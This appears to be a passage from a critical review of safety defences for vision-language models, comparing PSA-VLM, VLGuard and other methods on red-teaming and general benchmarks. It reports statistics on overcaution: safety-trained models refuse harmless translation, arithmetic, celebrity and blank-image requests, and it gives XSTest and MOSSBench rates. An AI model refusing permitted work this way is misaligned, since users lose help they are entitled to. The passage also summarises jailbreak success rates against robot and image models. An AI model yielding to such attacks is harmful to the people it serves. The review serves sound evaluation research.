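| IS-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL | Tasks completed | 66.5% | 29.8% | 59.2% |

Editing activations prevented far more harm than the safety prompt did and reduced ordinary performance less. The comparison is relevant to PSA-VLM, which also relies on written instructions, but isn't a direct test of that design because the safety prompt was present for every task. PSA-VLM adds a warning only when it predicts a risk, which should interfere less with harmless requests.

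The method also worked against instructions written to trick the robot. On BadRobot, a collection of such attacks, the attack success rate fell from 73.8% to 6.3% for Llama-3.2-Vision and from 29.5% to 5.4% for Qwen2-VL. On RoboPair, which interferes with how the model generates actions, the rate was still 19.5%, down from 50.3% and about the same as the 20.3% with an earlier defence.

The IS-Bench results don't fit the paper's definitions. With SAFE-Dict, the reported share of tasks completed safely rose from 27.3% to 72.5%, but only 59.2% of tasks were completed at all. If both figures count all tasks, the share completed safely can't be larger than the share completed. If the safe share counts only completed tasks, the proportion of all tasks completed safely rose from about 18% to 43%, which would still be a large improvement.

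Wen and colleagues also report that suppressing a single concept mainly affects the hazardous tasks connected with it. An operator would need this kind of selectivity from PSA-VLM's category switches. But the dictionary transfers only partly to new settings. A dictionary built from IS-Bench reduced harmful actions on Libero-Harm from 73.4% to 27.6%, while one built for Libero-Harm reduced them to 10.9%.

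The method's developers acknowledge that it can't reliably detect a danger missing from its dictionary. They argue that this matters less for robots because physical limits leave relatively few unsafe concepts, and they found little benefit in using more than 128 concepts. A VLM that answers questions about any image faces a much wider range of risks, including deception and political content, which a list of household objects would not cover.

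## How much safer the concept modules make the model

Liu and colleagues graded PSA-VLM's written answers separately from its predicted types and levels. Their main test was RTVLM, a benchmark from early 2024 for red teaming, which means testing a system with inputs chosen to make it fail.

### What RTVLM measures

*Red Teaming Visual Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents 5,200 questions about images, divided into ten tasks. Four of the tasks concern misleading material rather than harmful requests. In one, the question is about the singer Ed Sheeran's citizenship and the image shows an American flag, so a model that relies on the image gives the wrong country. Two related tasks show the right flag and a wrong one side by side, in either order. The other six tasks cover personal questions about celebrities and strangers, political scenes, racial scenes, CAPTCHAs, jailbreak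 instructions written inside an image, and résumés that the model has to invent for computer-generated portraits.

GPT-4V scored the model's answer from 0 to 10, using the image, the question and a scoring guide. For the résumés, the team used text-only GPT-4 so that the portraits couldn't trigger GPT-4V's own biases.

To check GPT-4V's grading, two people scored answers to 100 of the questions. The team counted scores of 1 to 5 as low and 6 to 10 as high, then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (1 is complete agreement). Kappa between the people and GPT-4V ranged from 0.81 to 0.95, depending on which model had written the answers. GPT-4V can evidently distinguish good answers from bad ones, but the check doesn't show that it can distinguish an 8 from a 9, and safety-trained models often differ by less than one point.

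### PSA-VLM's scores

The table gives the results for 7-billion-parameter models, with GPT-4V for comparison. The VLGuard column shows results for LLaVA-1.5 after LoRA training on the VLGuard dataset, with no concept modules.

| RTVLM task | LLaVA-1.5 | VLGuard | PSA-VLM, fine-tuned | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text | 8.52 | 8.54 | 8.62 | 9.28 |
| Misleading flag | 4.54 | 7.82 | 8.35 | 6.06 |
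| Two flags, right one first | 6.27 | 8.05 | 8.17 | 7.28 |
| Two flags, right one second | 5.83 | 8.25 | 8.32 | 7.23 |
| Celebrities and strangers | 4.38 | 7.63 | 8.90 | 7.04 |
| Politics | 6.03 | 7.20 | 8.00 | 7.32 |
| Race | 7.03 | 7.16 | 7.33 | 7.64 |
| CAPTCHAs | 7.07 | 8.34 | 7.74 | 9.95 |
| Jailbreaks | 7.14 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.59 |
| Résumés for portraits | 7.06 | 8.37 | 7.62 | 7.80 |
| Average | 6.39 | 8.09 | 8.26 | 7.92 |

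PSA-VLM's average is 1.87 points above the original LLaVA's. About two-thirds of that gain comes from the three flag tasks and the questions about people. The 13-billion-parameter model gained 1.91 points. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 2.04 for this model because they subtracted the scores of a different fine-tuned LLaVA.

PSA-VLM had a higher average score than GPT-4V, although GPT-4V scored higher on five of the ten tasks. GPT-4V also graded most of its own answers.

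### Did the same grader score both models?

Liu and colleagues took the scores for the original LLaVA, GPT-4V and eight other models from the RTVLM paper, but graded PSA-VLM, the VLGuard models and two more VLMs themselves. The 1.87-point gain is therefore valid only if both teams graded the same way.

There are reasons to doubt this. Liu and colleagues label their RTVLM results "GPT-4 scores" and their other image test results "GPT-4V scores". They may have used the two names interchangeably, but the choice of grader can change the scores a great deal. When Li and colleagues had both models grade the same 100 answers from the original 7B LLaVA, the average was 8.20 from GPT-4 and 6.27 from GPT-4V. That difference of 1.93 is larger than PSA-VLM's gain. GPT-4's average score was higher for all eight models in the comparison.

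On the misleading-flag task, the ten scores from the RTVLM paper range from 2.42 to 6.06, while those that Liu and colleagues graded themselves range from 6.23 to 8.61. This gap is suspicious because the higher group includes InternLM-XComposer2 and Llama-3-vision-alpha, which had neither VLGuard nor PSA-VLM training. Newer models may be better at ignoring flags, but a more generous grader would produce the same result.

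The scoring guides may have differed too. Both papers on the system also print the privacy guide under the heading for misleading content. It gives higher scores for refusing to reveal facts about strangers, which doesn't fit a question about flags. The duplication could be a mistake in the appendix, or the team could have used the wrong guide.

As noted earlier, the two teams also seem to have tested on different numbers of jailbreaks, 22 and about four. The original LLaVA's score suggests this, and so do the ten jailbreak scores in the RTVLM paper, which all fall within 0.01 of a whole number divided by 22. That would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Li and colleagues list 400 jailbreaks in their preprint, but the benchmark's contents evidently changed between versions, since they count 12 tasks in the conference paper.

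None of this affects comparisons between models that Liu and colleagues graded themselves. These include the comparisons with VLGuard and the team's ablation study.

### Separating the modules from the training data

In an ablation study, Liu and colleagues removed the safety head, the safety tokens or both from the fine-tuned 7B model to find out what each contributed. The first row below, for the original LLaVA, comes from their other tables.

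| Version | RTVLM | Politics | Pornography | Cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 6.39 | 7.00 | 1.19 | 5.67 |
| Neither head nor tokens | 7.59 | 6.97 | 1.51 | 6.34 |
| Tokens only | 7.63 | 6.84 | 1.61 | 6.43 |
| Head only | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.64 | 7.15 |
| Head and tokens | 8.26 | 8.91 | 6.82 | 7.20 |

The paper gives few details about the version with neither part. It is probably LLaVA after the same fine-tuning, since the complete version in the study is the fine-tuned one.

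Nearly all of the modules' safety gain comes from the safety head. Adding the head to the version with neither part raised the pornography score by more than six points and the political score by almost two. Adding only the tokens changed no score by more than 0.13. Adding the tokens to the head lowered the pornography score by 0.82, so the head alone was safer on that test. The study can't show whether the particular label mattered or only the presence of a warning.

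On RTVLM, the version trained without the head or tokens scored 7.59. If the grading was consistent, that training accounts for 1.20 of the 1.87-point gain, and the modules add the remaining 0.67. But with the language model frozen, the modules alone reached 8.18, which would attribute 1.79 points to them and leave 0.08 for the fine-tuning. The effects overlap because the modules and the fine-tuning can each produce much of the gain without the other.

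Fine-tuning raised the pornography score only from 1.19 to 1.51, even though the team's data included thousands of pornographic images. Perhaps the answers paired with those images were rarely refusals, or the harmless examples that made up most of Stage II outweighed them. The ablation shows that this recipe needed the safety head, though one built around written refusals might not.

### VLGuard gets close without concepts

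VLGuard is such a recipe. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) introduced the dataset and used it to fine-tune four versions of LLaVA-1.5 and another VLM, MiniGPT-v2. The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, fell from as high as 80% to zero in many of the tests, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues ran VLGuard-trained LLaVA models through their own tests. The table compares the LoRA versions with fine-tuned PSA-VLM.

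| Test | Size | VLGuard | PSA-VLM | PSA-VLM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTVLM | 7B | 8.09 | 8.26 | 0.17 |
| RTVLM | 13B | 8.15 | 8.46 | 0.31 |
| Politics | 7B | 7.58 | 8.91 | 1.33 |
| Politics | 13B | 7.25 | 9.13 | 1.88 |
| Pornography | 7B | 6.83 | 6.82 | −0.01 |
| Pornography | 13B | 7.57 | 8.72 | 1.15 |
| Cyberbullying | 7B | 7.33 | 7.20 | −0.13 |
| Cyberbullying | 13B | 7.42 | 7.45 | 0.03 |

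PSA-VLM clearly leads on politics at both sizes and on pornography at 13B. The other differences are small. Three-quarters of the 7B model's lead on RTVLM comes from the questions about celebrities and strangers. Its average lead on the other nine tasks is 0.05.

The comparison favours PSA-VLM because it trained on material much closer to the tests. RTVLM has hundreds of flag questions and about 2,000 résumé requests, many of them similar, so the team's random 80/20 split put questions in the test that closely resemble the training questions. The other three sets of test images also share sources with PSA-VLM's training images. VLGuard's training set, by contrast, was built for VLGuard's own benchmark, and PSA-VLM's data included 1,189 items from VLGuard.

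The large political lead could therefore come from the closed collection of political images, from the modules, or from both. Testing this would require training a plain LLaVA on all of PSA-VLM's risky images, each paired with a suitable refusal, and comparing it with the complete system. The team's closest comparison used a version with neither head nor tokens, but its pornography score suggests that it was a weak baseline.

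The team's three repeated runs cover only the fine-tuned 7B model, not the 13B model, the ablated versions or VLGuard, so a lead of 0.17 could be due to chance. The scores also don't show whether VLGuard makes a model refuse too many harmless requests, because none of these tests penalizes such refusals.

### Higher marks for explained refusals

In the scoring guide for pornographic images, a plain refusal earns 7 or 8, and a score of 9 or 10 requires an explanation and "positive guidance" for the user. The guides for privacy and cyberbullying also reward explanations and helpful advice.

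PSA-VLM's warnings prompt it to give responses that earn these marks. The lowest-level warnings include an instruction to provide "positive guidance to users", which is nearly the same wording as the scoring guide, and the highest-level warnings include an instruction to give a reason. A VLGuard model that refused just as often but more curtly would score lower. An explained refusal may well be better for users, but it doesn't prevent more harm than a plain one, and the average score combines harm prevention with helpfulness.

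Average scores also don't show how often a model fails. Suppose every answer about a pornographic image is either a bad description worth 1 point or a refusal. The fine-tuned 7B model's average of 6.82 would then mean it refused 83% of the time if refusals earned 8 points, but only 65% if they earned 10. The papers don't report the refusal rate, which an operator would probably want to know first.

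Even so, the rise from 1.19 to 6.82 is too large for polite wording to explain. A score near 1 means the original LLaVA usually engaged directly with the pornography, and a model can't average nearly 7 under this guide unless it mostly refuses or at least avoids the subject. This comparison is also sounder than the one on RTVLM because Liu and colleagues tested the original model themselves.

A small human comparison supports the same conclusion. Two experts compared anonymous answers to 100 questions, where each comparison paired PSA-VLM-7B with either the original LLaVA or GPT-4V. Liu and colleagues report that the experts rated PSA-VLM-7B as safer than the original LLaVA, but they give the results only in a chart and don't report how often the two experts agreed.

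### Resistance to attack

In the SafeVLM paper's text tests, described earlier, the modules reduced the success rate of attacks that add a suffix to the prompt only from 78.27% to 67.56%. About two in three of these attacks still succeeded, so the modules offer little protection against someone who knows the method. The PSA-VLM paper omits this result.

Liu and colleagues built the modules to detect risks in images, so a modest effect on text attacks is understandable. But the only image attacks they tested were the RTVLM jailbreaks, and the test set has about four of them. Neither paper reports results on images with pixel changes computed to steer the output, although both cite such attacks as a reason for the work. Both acknowledge that the defence "may be less effective against sophisticated adversarial attacks".

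### When the question gives the answer away

Zhang and colleagues found that shortcuts can give away the correct label in a safety benchmark. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited six benchmarks that label situations as safe or unsafe. They gave 14 open VLMs each request without its image and measured how well the models ranked the unsafe cases above the safe ones. They also looked for simple rules based on the image's size in pixels.

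| Benchmark | AUC from the request alone, best model | AUC from the request alone, median model | Accuracy of the size rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoliSafe | 0.914 | 0.831 | 56.1% at most |
| MOSSBench and SIUO | 0.760 | 0.706 | 58.2% at most |
| ASIMOV | 0.758 | 0.650 | 52.8% at most |
| MSSBench, robot tasks | 0.718 | 0.645 | 51.3% at most |
| MSSBench, chat | 0.500 | 0.500 | 82.3% |
| VSCBench | 0.500 | 0.500 | 51.3% at most |

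VSCBench and the chat part of MSSBench use the same request for safe and unsafe scenes, so a model that sees only the request can't do better than guessing. In the MSSBench chat set, however, the unsafe images tend to be larger, because the benchmark's designers took the safe images from COCO and the unsafe ones from the web. The rule "unsafe if the longest side exceeds 640 pixels" was right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 88.4%.

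SafeLLaVA's developers created the HoliSafe benchmark. In the pairs that Barrios and Barrios took from it, the two cases in each pair share an image, so only the request can distinguish them. Removing the image improved the ranking for seven of the 14 models. SafeLLaVA's low rate of harmful answers on HoliSafe is still useful evidence about its behaviour, but weaker evidence of how well it understands images.

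The audit doesn't include RTVLM, which has a similar weakness. Every CAPTCHA and jailbreak in RTVLM should be refused, and each task has its own style of question. A model trained on 80% of the benchmark could learn when to refuse from the wording alone. Li and colleagues included no harmless versions of these questions to expose the shortcut.

Barrios and Barrios also found that models can rank a danger correctly but leave it out of their answers. In one example, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. One picture shows a rail yard from above, and the other was taken by someone standing on the track. Two small models gave the second picture a higher probability of being unsafe, but both models' normal answers explained shutter speeds without mentioning the track.

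The researchers repeated this with 150 pairs of scenes. Both models' risk scores put at least 92% of the pairs in the right order. In their ordinary answers, one model gave warnings for 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones, while the other did so for roughly a quarter of each. A model's risk scores are therefore a poor substitute for checking its answers. PSA-VLM's written warnings are a sensible response to this problem because they give the language model a verdict it can use when answering.

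### How researchers measure multimodal safety now

Newer evaluations tend to report rates instead of average scores, and they measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of harmful requests a model refuses, the share of harmless requests it refuses, and its success at an ordinary task. Another VLM, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judges each answer.

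Each of the 15,401 harmful requests appears twice, once as a question to answer in words and once as a request to mark a point or draw a box on the image. In one example, a user asks which object to place on a conveyor belt so that it will injure someone. A robot could act directly on a box drawn around that object.

Across five VLMs, the average refusal rates were:

| Kind of harmful request | Answer in words | Point or box |
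|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social bias | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Dangerous physical situations | 43.8% | 12.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious of the five models, refused 93.6% of direct-harm requests when the answer was in words but 74.1% when it was a point or box. Safety instructions in the prompt helped some models and not others. On direct harm, they raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's refusals of point-and-box requests from 7.7% to as much as 35.4%, while VisionReasoner-7B never refused more than 4% of them. PSA-VLM also relies on written instructions, which Liu and colleagues tested only on answers in words.

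Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the open models, without concept modules, on examples of refusals, harmless requests and ordinary pointing tasks. For Qwen3-VL-8B, refusals of direct-harm requests rose from 78.0% to 92.9% in words and from 9.7% to 96.5% for points and boxes. Its success at ordinary pointing barely changed, from 65.5% to 65.4%. When they removed the refusals in point-and-box form from the training data, the model refused only 1.8% of harmful requests of that kind, fewer than before any safety training.

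## The cost to ordinary image-and-text tasks

A model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing every request, so a safety score means little without a measure of how the model handles harmless requests. Liu and colleagues claim that PSA-VLM's safety modules barely affect ordinary performance, and support this with results on three public benchmarks.

MMBench and SEED-Bench consist of multiple-choice questions, mostly about single images, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. MMBench repeats each question with the options in different orders, and the model gets credit only if it is right every time. MME has yes-or-no questions in 14 tasks. Ten test perception, such as counting objects or naming a landmark, and four test "cognition", such as translation and arithmetic.

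Each MME image comes with two questions, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". The score for a task is the percentage of questions the model gets right plus the percentage of images for which it gets both right. The maximum is 200 per task and 2,800 overall. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50 on every task.

| 7B model | MMBench | SEED-Bench | MME, perception | MME, total |
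|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 64.3 | 61.6 | 1487.9 | 1773.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 after red-teaming training, no modules | 66.8 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| PSA-VLM, language model frozen | 66.8 | 65.3 | 1479.5 | 1762.7 |
| PSA-VLM, fine-tuned | 68.5 | 63.7 | 1458.8 | 1753.8 |
| PSA-VLM, without the images it flagged | 71.9 | 65.1 | 1484.4 | 1784.4 |

With the language model frozen, PSA-VLM gained 2.5 points on MMBench and 3.7 on SEED-Bench, and lost 0.6% on MME. Liu and colleagues quote scores of 68.5 on MMBench and 65.3 on SEED-Bench in their text, but the first is from the fine-tuned version and the second is from the frozen one. They report no general benchmark results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

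PSA-VLM's gain on SEED-Bench may not be real. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* reports a score of 61.6 for the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5. For the 7B version, it reports 58.6 on all questions and about 66 on the image questions alone. If Liu and colleagues tested PSA-VLM only on the image questions, its 65.3 is roughly what the unmodified model would have scored.

### MME before the team adjusted the filter

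The MME result in the table comes from a second attempt. With its first filter, PSA-VLM scored 1470.4, 17% below the original LLaVA. The team then looked at which harmless images the model had refused to discuss and loosened the conditions for a warning, which they call condition tuning, and the score rose to 1762.7.

Six tasks account for almost all of the difference:

| MME task | Before tuning | After tuning | What the filter took the images for |
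|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 23.2 | 144.1 | Privacy risks |
| Film posters | 73.6 | 133.6 | Deceptive advertising |
| Translation | 0.0 | 50.0 | Illegal content, such as jailbreaks |
| Code | 59.2 | 80.0 | Illegal content, such as jailbreaks |
| Arithmetic | 22.5 | 34.7 | Illegal content, such as jailbreaks |
| Artworks | 103.3 | 121.2 | Pornography, if they showed nudity |
| The other eight tasks | 1188.6 | 1199.1 | |

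A score of 0 on translation means that the model answered no questions correctly. One question shows five Chinese characters on a plain background and asks whether "a delicious dinner" is a suitable translation. The filter probably flagged it because of its training data, in which the jailbreak examples were instructions written inside images and the CAPTCHAs were also pictures of text. These examples gave the classifier little basis for distinguishing a picture of dangerous text from any other picture of text.

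In the celebrity questions, the user asks, for example, whether an actor in a red box is Hugh Jackman. The classifier had learned "privacy" partly from 1,000 pictures of celebrities, so it applied its training correctly. Whether a model should name famous people is a policy question. Some operators would want it to refuse, whereas nobody would want it to refuse to add two numbers because they appear in a photograph.

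Fine-tuning the language model on tens of thousands of harmless examples did not correct these errors. Before condition tuning, the fine-tuned version scored 24.4 on celebrities and 0 on translation, almost the same as the frozen version. This makes sense if the safety modules stayed frozen in Stage II, as the SafeVLM paper states, because the classifiers would have flagged the same images and the language model would have received the same warnings.

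Condition tuning got the model to answer more questions, but it is less clear that it restored the model's accuracy. Its translation score of exactly 50 is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. The arithmetic score stayed below 50, so the filter may still have blocked some of those questions. Neither paper gives the original LLaVA's results by task, but its total for the four cognition tasks was 285.7, compared with 283.2 for PSA-VLM after tuning, so LLaVA probably wasn't much better at them.

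### Did tuning hide the cost or repair the filter?

Condition tuning makes the published MME score a poor estimate of how well PSA-VLM would handle new images. Liu and colleagues found the errors on MME, changed the filter to remove them, and reported the score on the same benchmark. Nobody has adjusted the filter for the restaurant menus, medical forms or maps that users might upload. The 17% loss is probably closer to what an operator would see when first using the system on a new kind of image.

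The looser filter may also have made the model less safe. PSA-VLM's largest gain on RTVLM came on questions about celebrities and strangers, and its MME score rose most on the celebrity task when the team loosened the filter. If both results depend on the same privacy rule, loosening it could remove some of the safety gain along with the false alarms. The paper doesn't specify which filter produced the safety scores or exactly what the team changed, so the safety and MME results may come from differently configured systems.

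The main results on general benchmarks seem to come from two versions of the filter. The MME score is from the adjusted filter, but the MMBench and SEED-Bench scores match, after rounding, the 66.8 and 65.28 that the model scored with the original filter in a separate experiment. This would not matter if the adjustment left those two scores unchanged, but the paper does not report scores from before and after it.

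The results can also be interpreted more favourably, because the team could see that the model had labelled translation exercises as illegal content and fixed much of the problem without retraining. The adjustment recovered 96% of the lost points. The combined score on the six affected tasks doubled from 281.8 to 563.6, while the other eight tasks gained only 10.5 points combined. An operator would want a repair to be this selective. If the model had simply refused without labelling the content, the team would have had to guess the reason for each refusal and perhaps collect new training data to correct it.

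Both interpretations are partly right. The experiment shows that people can use readable labels to find and reduce false alarms, but not that the filter lowers performance only slightly for users whose images nobody has examined. To find out, the team could have adjusted the filter on half of MME, tested it on the other half and on an unrelated benchmark, and repeated the safety tests with the same settings.

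### More harmless training images

The team also tried to reduce false alarms through training. In Stage I, they varied the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 40,000 and tested each version with the original filter:

| Clean samples | MMBench | SEED-Bench | MME, perception | MME, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66.7 | 62.56 | 1141.7 | 1326.4 |
| 3,000 | 66.8 | 65.28 | 1268.7 | 1470.7 |
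| 5,000 | 68.3 | 64.51 | 1318.7 | 1520.6 |
| 10,000 | 69.0 | 65.05 | 1367.5 | 1602.7 |
| 20,000 | 69.6 | 65.39 | 1411.6 | 1663.4 |
| 40,000 | 70.0 | 65.17 | 1430.8 | 1668.6 |

The MME score rose by 342 points from the smallest set to the largest, although doubling the set size from 20,000 to 40,000 added only five points. The best version still scored 105 points below the original LLaVA. But risk classification worsened when the set grew beyond about 3,000, so the team chose that size, which gave the second-lowest MME score of the six versions.

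The mix of training examples can produce this trade-off even when the images themselves look no different to the classifier. A classifier trained on more clean images learns to expect clean images. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{p(\text{risky} \mid v)}{p(\text{clean} \mid v)} = \frac{p(v \mid \text{risky})}{p(v \mid \text{clean})} \times \frac{N_{\text{risky}}}{N_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here v is the image, the first fraction on the right measures how strongly its appearance suggests a risk, and each N is the number of risky or clean training examples. Suppose a film poster's appearance is twice as likely among risky images as among clean ones. With 11,199 risky examples and 3,000 clean ones, the odds are 2 × 3.73, so the classifier gives the poster an 88% chance of being risky and triggers a warning. With 40,000 clean examples, the odds are 2 × 0.28, so the chance falls to 36% and the same poster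 triggers no warning.

Liu and colleagues balanced their samples, which may have weakened this effect, but they also blame the imbalance for the falling accuracy. They prefer to use about as many "clean" examples as there are in the largest risk category, which had 3,370. This is sensible for training a classifier to tell seven classes apart, but it's a poor match for a public chatbot, where nearly every image is harmless.

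An operator could correct for the mismatch after training by rescaling the probabilities to reflect how common risky images are in use. The MME results suggest that such changes can help more than adding data. The adjusted filter with 3,000 clean samples scored 1762.7, about 94 points more than the original filter with 40,000. But the team had adjusted that filter to MME, so the comparison favours it.

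### Why MMBench improved

The frozen PSA-VLM's gain on MMBench is more likely to come from extra training than from its safety modules, which detect risks such as pornography and privacy violations and would not be expected to help with multiple-choice questions. The PSA-VLM paper lists a version of LLaVA-1.5 without these modules that appears to have had only fine-tuning on red-teaming data, and it matched the frozen PSA-VLM's MMBench score of 66.8.

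The experiment with clean samples supports the same conclusion. The MMBench score rose from 66.7 to 70.0 as the team added harmless examples without changing the modules. The language model was frozen, but Stage I also trained the safety tokens to help it produce good answers, so the tokens could have improved ordinary answers as well as cautious ones. Part of the gain could also come from fewer false alarms.

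A fair test would compare PSA-VLM with a LLaVA model that had the same additional training but not its modules. The team trained something close to this for its ablation study but tested it only on safety, so the modules could have lowered the MMBench score despite the reported gain of 2.5 points. For example, if the extra training alone would have raised the score by four points and the modules lowered it by 1.5, the gain would still be 2.5.

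Another problem with the highest MMBench score, 71.9, is that Liu and colleagues calculated it after removing the images that PSA-VLM had flagged as unsafe. They describe the result as "a noticeable improvement". But the original LLaVA was scored on every image, while PSA-VLM was not scored on the questions it had refused, most of which would otherwise have counted as mistakes.

The size of this effect follows from the scores. If f is the share of questions removed and a is the model's accuracy on them, then

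$$68.5 = (1-f) \times 71.9 + f \times a$$

This assumes that the 71.9 belongs to the fine-tuned version, which is listed just above it. f is 4.7% if the model got all the removed questions wrong, and larger if it got some right. So at least one in 21 questions in MMBench, a benchmark of ordinary questions, involved an image that the model flagged. Liu and colleagues treat these flags as a sign of the model's sensitivity to risk, but acknowledge that some flagged images were harmless, particularly in MME.

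Removing the questions raised the score by 3.4 points without changing the model. The original LLaVA might also have gained from this. If 4.7% of the questions were removed, its score on the rest could be from 62.5 to 67.5, depending on how many of the removed questions it had answered correctly. A proper comparison needs LLaVA's score on the remaining questions, which the paper doesn't give.

### Over-refusal on tests designed to find it

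General benchmarks contain few questions that sound dangerous, so they can miss a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. After Liu and colleagues added the safety modules, the 7B model answered 76.89% of the safe questions on XSTest, the text test described earlier, down from 91.20%. The PSA-VLM paper does not report this result.

With the modules, the model refused about 38 more of XSTest's 200 unsafe questions and about 36 more of its 250 safe ones. The model became slightly better at telling them apart. The gap between the share of safe questions it answered and the share of unsafe ones it answered grew from 64.7 to 69.4 percentage points, and fine-tuning raised it to 71.1. Even so, most of the change was a general increase in caution, since the model refused almost as many additional safe questions as unsafe ones. XSTest has no images, so it doesn't measure how refusal rates would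 change when a user also uploads a photograph.

MOSSBench tests over-refusal with 300 harmless pairs of images and questions. In some, an object looks more dangerous than it is. In others, the picture contains something harmful but the request opposes the harm. In the rest, only a far-fetched interpretation would make the request dangerous. Liu and colleagues noted in the PSA-VLM paper that they had no such dataset for VLMs, and nobody has published MOSSBench results for their model.

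*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied other safety training by testing InternVL2.5-8B, an open VLM, before and after three kinds of fine-tuning. The MOSSBench figures below appear to be refusal rates, since each one corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 300. MSSBench pairs each request with a safe scene and an unsafe one.

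| InternVL2.5-8B | Refusals on MOSSBench | Correct on safe MSSBench scenes | Correct on unsafe MSSBench scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.7% | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| Safety training on text | 26.7% | 99.3% | 1.0% |
| VLGuard | 87.3% | 63.3% | 60.3% |
| MIRage | 20.3% | 87.7% | 40.0% |

Training on VLGuard, which came close to PSA-VLM's safety scores without concepts, made this model refuse most of the harmless requests in MOSSBench. To find out why, Ding and colleagues gave the VLGuard-trained model the safe MSSBench requests with different images. It refused 42.5% of them with the proper photograph, 48.7% with a blank white image and 38.0% with no image. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the rates were 32.6%, 42.2% and 17.6%. A white image can't contain a risk, so the models had evidently learned to associate the presence of an image with refusal.

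The team traced this habit to the training answers. Most of VLGuard's answers to unsafe requests are short refusals that begin "I'm sorry". When the team replaced these refusals with answers that explained the danger, the models kept more of their general ability. On one benchmark with several images per question, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 62.9% to 45.8% with the original answers but only to 61.8% with the new ones.

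The damage also varied with the model. After VLGuard training, LLaVA-1.5-13B responded correctly to 95% to 98% of the safe MSSBench scenes, compared with 99.7% before. VLGuard may therefore cause much less over-refusal in the LLaVA family, which PSA-VLM uses, than in InternVL2.5.

MIRage, Ding and colleagues' own method, uses 4,000 training examples from their Multi-Image Safety dataset (MIS). Each pairs two images, such as a camera and a bedroom, with a request, and the combination implies something dangerous. The training answers describe both images, reason about the danger and then give a safe response. The team added only 500 ordinary examples to preserve general ability.

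Average accuracy on five general benchmarks rose from 60.47% to 61.30%. When the researchers used the same images with answers that began "I'm sorry", it fell to 59.86%. They conclude that their method improves safety without reducing general capability.

After MIRage training, the model's refusals on MOSSBench more than tripled and its accuracy on safe MSSBench scenes fell by 12 points, even though its average general-performance score rose. PSA-VLM's higher MMBench score is therefore weak evidence that it handles harmless requests well.

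### Defences that act on every request or only on some

The cost to ordinary use depends on how often a defence interferes and how much damage it does each time. For harmless inputs, the total loss can be written as

$$\text{loss} = (1-f)\,d_0 + f\,d_1$$

Here f is the share of harmless inputs that the defence flags, d₁ is the average performance loss on those inputs, and d₀ is the average performance loss on the rest. PSA-VLM's warnings affect only flagged inputs, so they contribute only to d₁. Its safety tokens and Stage II training affect every answer, so they can also contribute to d₀.

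Some defences treat every input the same way. *DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surrounds each image with a trainable border 30 pixels wide, shrinking the original picture from 336 to 276 pixels on each side to make room. Training adjusts the border so that harmful requests, but not harmless ones, move the model's internal vectors further in a direction associated with harmfulness. The system also adds a written safety instruction to every question.

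The team compared this with five other defences on LLaVA-1.5-13B, which scored 1818 on MME without protection:

| Defence | What it adds to every input | MME | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGuard | Small pixel changes and text | 1356 | −25.4% |
| ESIII | Small pixel changes and text | 1403 | −22.8% |
| AdaShield-S | Fixed text | 1538 | −15.4% |
| PAT | Optimised text | 1582 | −13.0% |
| DAVSP | Border and text | 1602 | −11.9% |
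| AdaShield-A | Text adapted to the input | 1606 | −11.7% |

PSA-VLM's 17% loss before tuning is within the range of losses for these defences, none of which uses concepts. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but it doesn't suggest that a concept-based filter causes an unusually large loss. AdaShield-S also shows that adding a sentence of text to every question can greatly reduce performance. DAVSP adds the same sentence but scored higher, perhaps because its training included harmless examples.

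Nearly all of DAVSP's loss was in perception, where its score fell from 1531 to 1318, while cognition fell only from 287 to 284. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of longer answers, barely fell. On a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B, the MME score fell by 6.2%, about half as much as on the older model.

Zhang and colleagues then tried using the border only when a separate check judged the model's first answer unsafe. This removed most of the loss in general performance, but also some of the protection. MME rose to 1822, slightly above the 1798 they give for the unprotected model in that experiment. On FigStep, a set of harmful requests written inside images, the model resisted 86.8% of attacks, compared with 94.2% when the border was always present and 43.0% with no defence.

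*SafeRI* applies the same principle while the model is writing. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, argue that permanent safety training imposes a "safety-alignment tax" because it alters answers that were already safe. They keep the VLM frozen and train a small detector to judge, before each new token, whether the answer is about to become dangerous. The detector controls a gate g on a set of LoRA matrices:

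$$W^{(g)} = W + g\,\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

When g is 0, the model uses only its original weights W, so its token probabilities are unchanged and d₀ in the loss formula is exactly zero. When the detector finds a risk, g becomes 1 from the next token onwards, and the LoRA matrices steer the answer towards a safe ending. g returns to 0 after a fixed number of tokens in which the detector finds no further risk.

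Ma and colleagues report that the method preserves general ability in several VLMs. The remaining loss in performance depends on the detector, which they acknowledge will interfere with harmless answers if it is trained to react too early and let some unsafe text through if it is trained to react too late. The detector gives a risk score without identifying the kind of risk, so an operator who noticed false alarms could raise the threshold but couldn't exempt a category such as translation.

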